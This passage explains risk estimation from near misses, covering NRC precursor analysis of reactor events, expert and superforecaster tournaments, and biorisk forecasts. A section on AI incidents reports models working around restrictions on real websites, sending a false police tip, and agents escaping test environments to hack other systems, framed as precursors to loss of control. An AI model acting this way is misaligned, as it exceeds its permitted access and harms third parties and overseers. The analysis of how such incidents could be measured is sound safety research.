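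conditional core damage probability = Pr(core damage | what actually happened)

If equipment was broken but nothing triggered an emergency, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted, up to a year. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

For example, a storm hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa on August 10, 2020, with gusts above 100 miles an hour that damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor shut down, two diesel generators supplied electricity, and a steam-driven pump kept water in the reactor. Debris clogged a strainer on the cooling water for one generator, and workers bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned about 25 hours later, and the core was never damaged.

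The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) entered these facts into a model of the plant. It set the probability of losing outside power to 1 and that of every other kind of initial emergency to 0. It marked the strainer as clogged, a fire pump as out for maintenance, and outside power as unavailable for at least 12 hours.

The analysts treated equipment differently if it had worked during the storm. Both generators ran throughout, but the model still gave them a chance of failing because they might fail in another storm. The estimated probability of core damage was one in 1,250, with a 90% range from one in 10,000 to one in 500. In the most likely path to core damage, both generators and both steam-driven pumps fail and nobody restores power within half an hour.

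The storm provided evidence about the first steps toward an accident, but the rest of the estimate came from a model and is sensitive to assumptions that the storm did not test. After Fukushima, US plants bought portable generators and pumps, and the analysts assumed that Duane Arnold's staff could have used them. Without that assumption, the estimated probability would have been about ten times higher. The analysts had little data on how reliable such equipment is, so they assumed that it fails three times as often as permanent equipment.

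Adding up many near misses gives an accident rate even when there are no accidents:

estimated accident rate = sum of the conditional probabilities / reactor-years

Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years, plants have one near miss with an 8 in 10,000 chance of becoming an accident and fifty with a 1 in 100,000 chance each. These probabilities add up to 0.0013, so the estimated accident rate is 1.3 in a million per reactor-year. The first near miss accounts for more than half of that rate.

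The real record is just as uneven. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator that tracked only the number of precursors could easily miss a rise in risk.

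Even mandatory reporting has gaps. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, from which the NRC identified nine precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth, a generator failure that the Waterford plant in Louisiana had not reported.

Near misses can also expose an error in a model before an accident does. In March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the electrical cables. The study concluded that fires contributed almost nothing to the overall risk, but Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC's program evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Browns Ferry was one of only three with a conditional probability above one in ten.

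### AI incidents as near misses

AI developers have begun to disclose events that look like near misses. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, which Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…* (October 2026), a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

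Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes questions from the European Commission about how the companies contain and test their models. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

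An agent that leaves its test environment has completed a step that appears in many loss-of-control scenarios. The NRC's method would use such an event to estimate a probability of catastrophe, but it requires three kinds of information that are not available for AI incidents.

| What the method needs | US nuclear plants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A count of exposure | Reactor-years | No standard public count of tasks or hours |
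| Complete reports | Federal rules list the events that plants must report | Mostly what developers detect and decide to disclose |
| The remaining steps to disaster | A risk model for each plant | No agreed model |

An incident rate depends on how many opportunities there were for an incident. If agents leave their test environments ten times in a year, the rate is one in 1,000 if they had 10,000 opportunities, but one in a million if they had ten million. If incidents double to 20 the next year while opportunities quadruple, the rate halves. Developers could count the opportunities, since their own systems record what agents do. They would have to agree on the unit, because an hour of summarizing documents is not comparable with an hour of attacking a simulated network.

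Incomplete reporting can reverse a comparison between companies. If one developer detects nine of its ten incidents and another detects five of its 50, the second looks safer because it watches its models less closely, much as a harsher judge can make a group of defendants look safer. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", but its definition excludes most minor failures, which a precursor program would mainly use.

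The reports that do exist also describe a selected group of cases. Anthropic's finding that the model usually worked around a restriction comes from cases where something had gone wrong. We can't use it to estimate how often models stop when they meet a restriction, because incident reports don't cover agents that stopped. Anthropic also suspended internet access, which reduced the danger but made it impossible to observe what its models would have done with that access. This is the selective-labels problem again, and here the developer could reduce it by publishing how often agents met restrictions and what they did each time.

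The hardest gap to fill is the lack of an agreed path to catastrophe. At Duane Arnold, analysts could list the generators and pumps that still had to fail. For an agent that has entered someone else's computer, one modeller might assume three more steps with a 10% chance each, which gives one in 1,000. Another might assume 1% each, which gives one in a million, and no data can settle the disagreement. Multiplying the probabilities may also be wrong, since a tendency to work around restrictions could make every later step more likely.

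We often don't know what prevented worse harm. A working generator is a barrier with a known failure rate, but an agent that stops after finishing its assigned task may have had no barrier in its way and simply no reason to continue. To estimate how likely a similar agent would be to continue, we would need to know how often models have aims that would lead them to do so, and incident reports don't contain that information.

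Jackson and colleagues note that near misses which might stand in for AI catastrophes are not well documented. With better records, modellers could check individual steps in a scenario model, though they would still not have a credible probability of catastrophe soon. For example, if they assumed that agents leave a certain kind of test environment once in 10,000 attempts, but the records showed once in 100, they would know which number to change. Engineers similarly used real events to correct how their reactor models represented operators and shared causes of failure.

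### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Where there are no incidents to count, governments and companies often rely on expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine experts' probability judgments. The largest test of this method for global catastrophes was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, recruited 169 people for it. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead.

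The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, gave forecasters who disagreed about existential risk four months to persuade each other and the chance to earn money for doing so. Neither side changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people search harder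 for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome could soon show them to be wrong.

The medians depend partly on who took part and how the researchers asked. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the Effective Altruism community, where concern about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect tournament participants less, but the researchers had not tested this.

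### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Among the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the forecasters' clearest failure was on AI. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
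|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The same rapid improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to a single test than to four independent ones. Each outcome alone favors the experts' forecasts by only 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, whereas treating the four as independent would put the combined ratio at about 65 to 1.

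The forecasters were sometimes too cautious about technology, but they were too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Their median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

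Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the risks by 2100, so it did not show whose long-term estimates to trust, which the organizers had hoped it would. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because 38 questions are few and the groups differed little in accuracy. But the result does not support using forecasters' track records to settle the argument about AI.

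### When nobody can collect the score

Forecasting contests usually use scoring rules that reward honesty. A common one, the Brier score, penalizes a forecast p by (p − Y)², where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For a forecaster who really believes that the chance is q:

expected penalty = (1 − q) × p² + q × (1 − p)²

The penalty is lowest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting what she believes. If the event would end the contest and kill everyone in it, nobody ever applies the second term:

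expected penalty that anyone applies = (1 − q) × p²

This is lowest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes, so one who thinks extinction has a 10% chance can always improve her score by reporting zero. This incentive problem is separate from the dispute over whether survivors can learn from their own survival.

Waiting for the outcome would not help much even if forecasters ignored the incentive. Suppose one group gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.12%. The first group then gives an 80% chance of no catastrophe, and the second gives 99.88%. If no catastrophe happens, the evidence after three-quarters of a century would favor the second group by only 1.25 to 1.

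Reciprocal scoring lets organizers pay forecasters as soon as the forecasts are in, without waiting for the outcome. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of another capable group and earns more the closer she comes. If she expects that group to work hard and reason well, she should predict its median to be her own best estimate of the truth.

The method gives a forecaster no reason to report evidence that she alone has. If she believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 1%, she scores best by answering 1%. If both groups make the same mistake, they will agree and everyone will score well. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgment in general, or just been closer to the majority. As with the doctors who guessed whether coma patients would have recovered, agreement among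 forecasters does not show that they are right.

Short-term indicator questions are a second substitute. Their answers will be known within a few years and would change people's minds about the larger risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in spring 2023. The groups spent eight weeks looking for such questions. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

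The value of a question depends on how far each possible answer would move someone. One example in the study is a worried participant who starts at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and that it would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to her present view:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

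A question can therefore be informative even if its answer would not, on average, raise or lower her estimate. It can bring two people's estimates closer only if they expect different answers or would react differently to the same answer.

One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. The agents that left their test environments in 2026 are relevant to this question, but leaving doesn't show that an agent can survive and spread outside.

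The sceptics and the worried group disagreed partly about timing. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. Questions that can be answered by 2030 can do little to show whether such harm will come this century or later.

### Forecasts of biological risk

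The institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) linked a forecast of disaster to a capability test. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled forecasters, to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. It fell back to about 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

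Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by the time the study came out. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk had become five times as high. But experts who imagined such a system in the 2030s may also have imagined other advances by then, so the 1.5% may not apply to a system that passed the test years earlier.

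The same kinds of people who underestimated what a model could do on a test overestimated how much models would help novices in the Cambridge laboratory trial. Multiplying every forecast of AI risk by a single correction factor would therefore fix one error and worsen the other.

Future epidemics will be a poor check on the experts' numbers, because a decade without one would be likely whether the yearly risk was 0.3% or 1.5%. The assumptions behind the numbers are easier to test. Researchers can repeat the laboratory trial with newer models, and governments can send test orders to DNA suppliers to see how many get past the screening.

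Forecasters have recently changed their views on AI's abilities more than on ways of checking its dangers. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), participants estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050, so the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts.

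AI systems now make such forecasts too. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. Bots can answer thousands of short-term questions cheaply, so researchers could use far more than 38 questions to test whether short-term accuracy is linked to estimates of long-term risk. If they found a link, they would still need to know whether the more accurate bots had reasoned better about catastrophe or had only absorbed different people's opinions.
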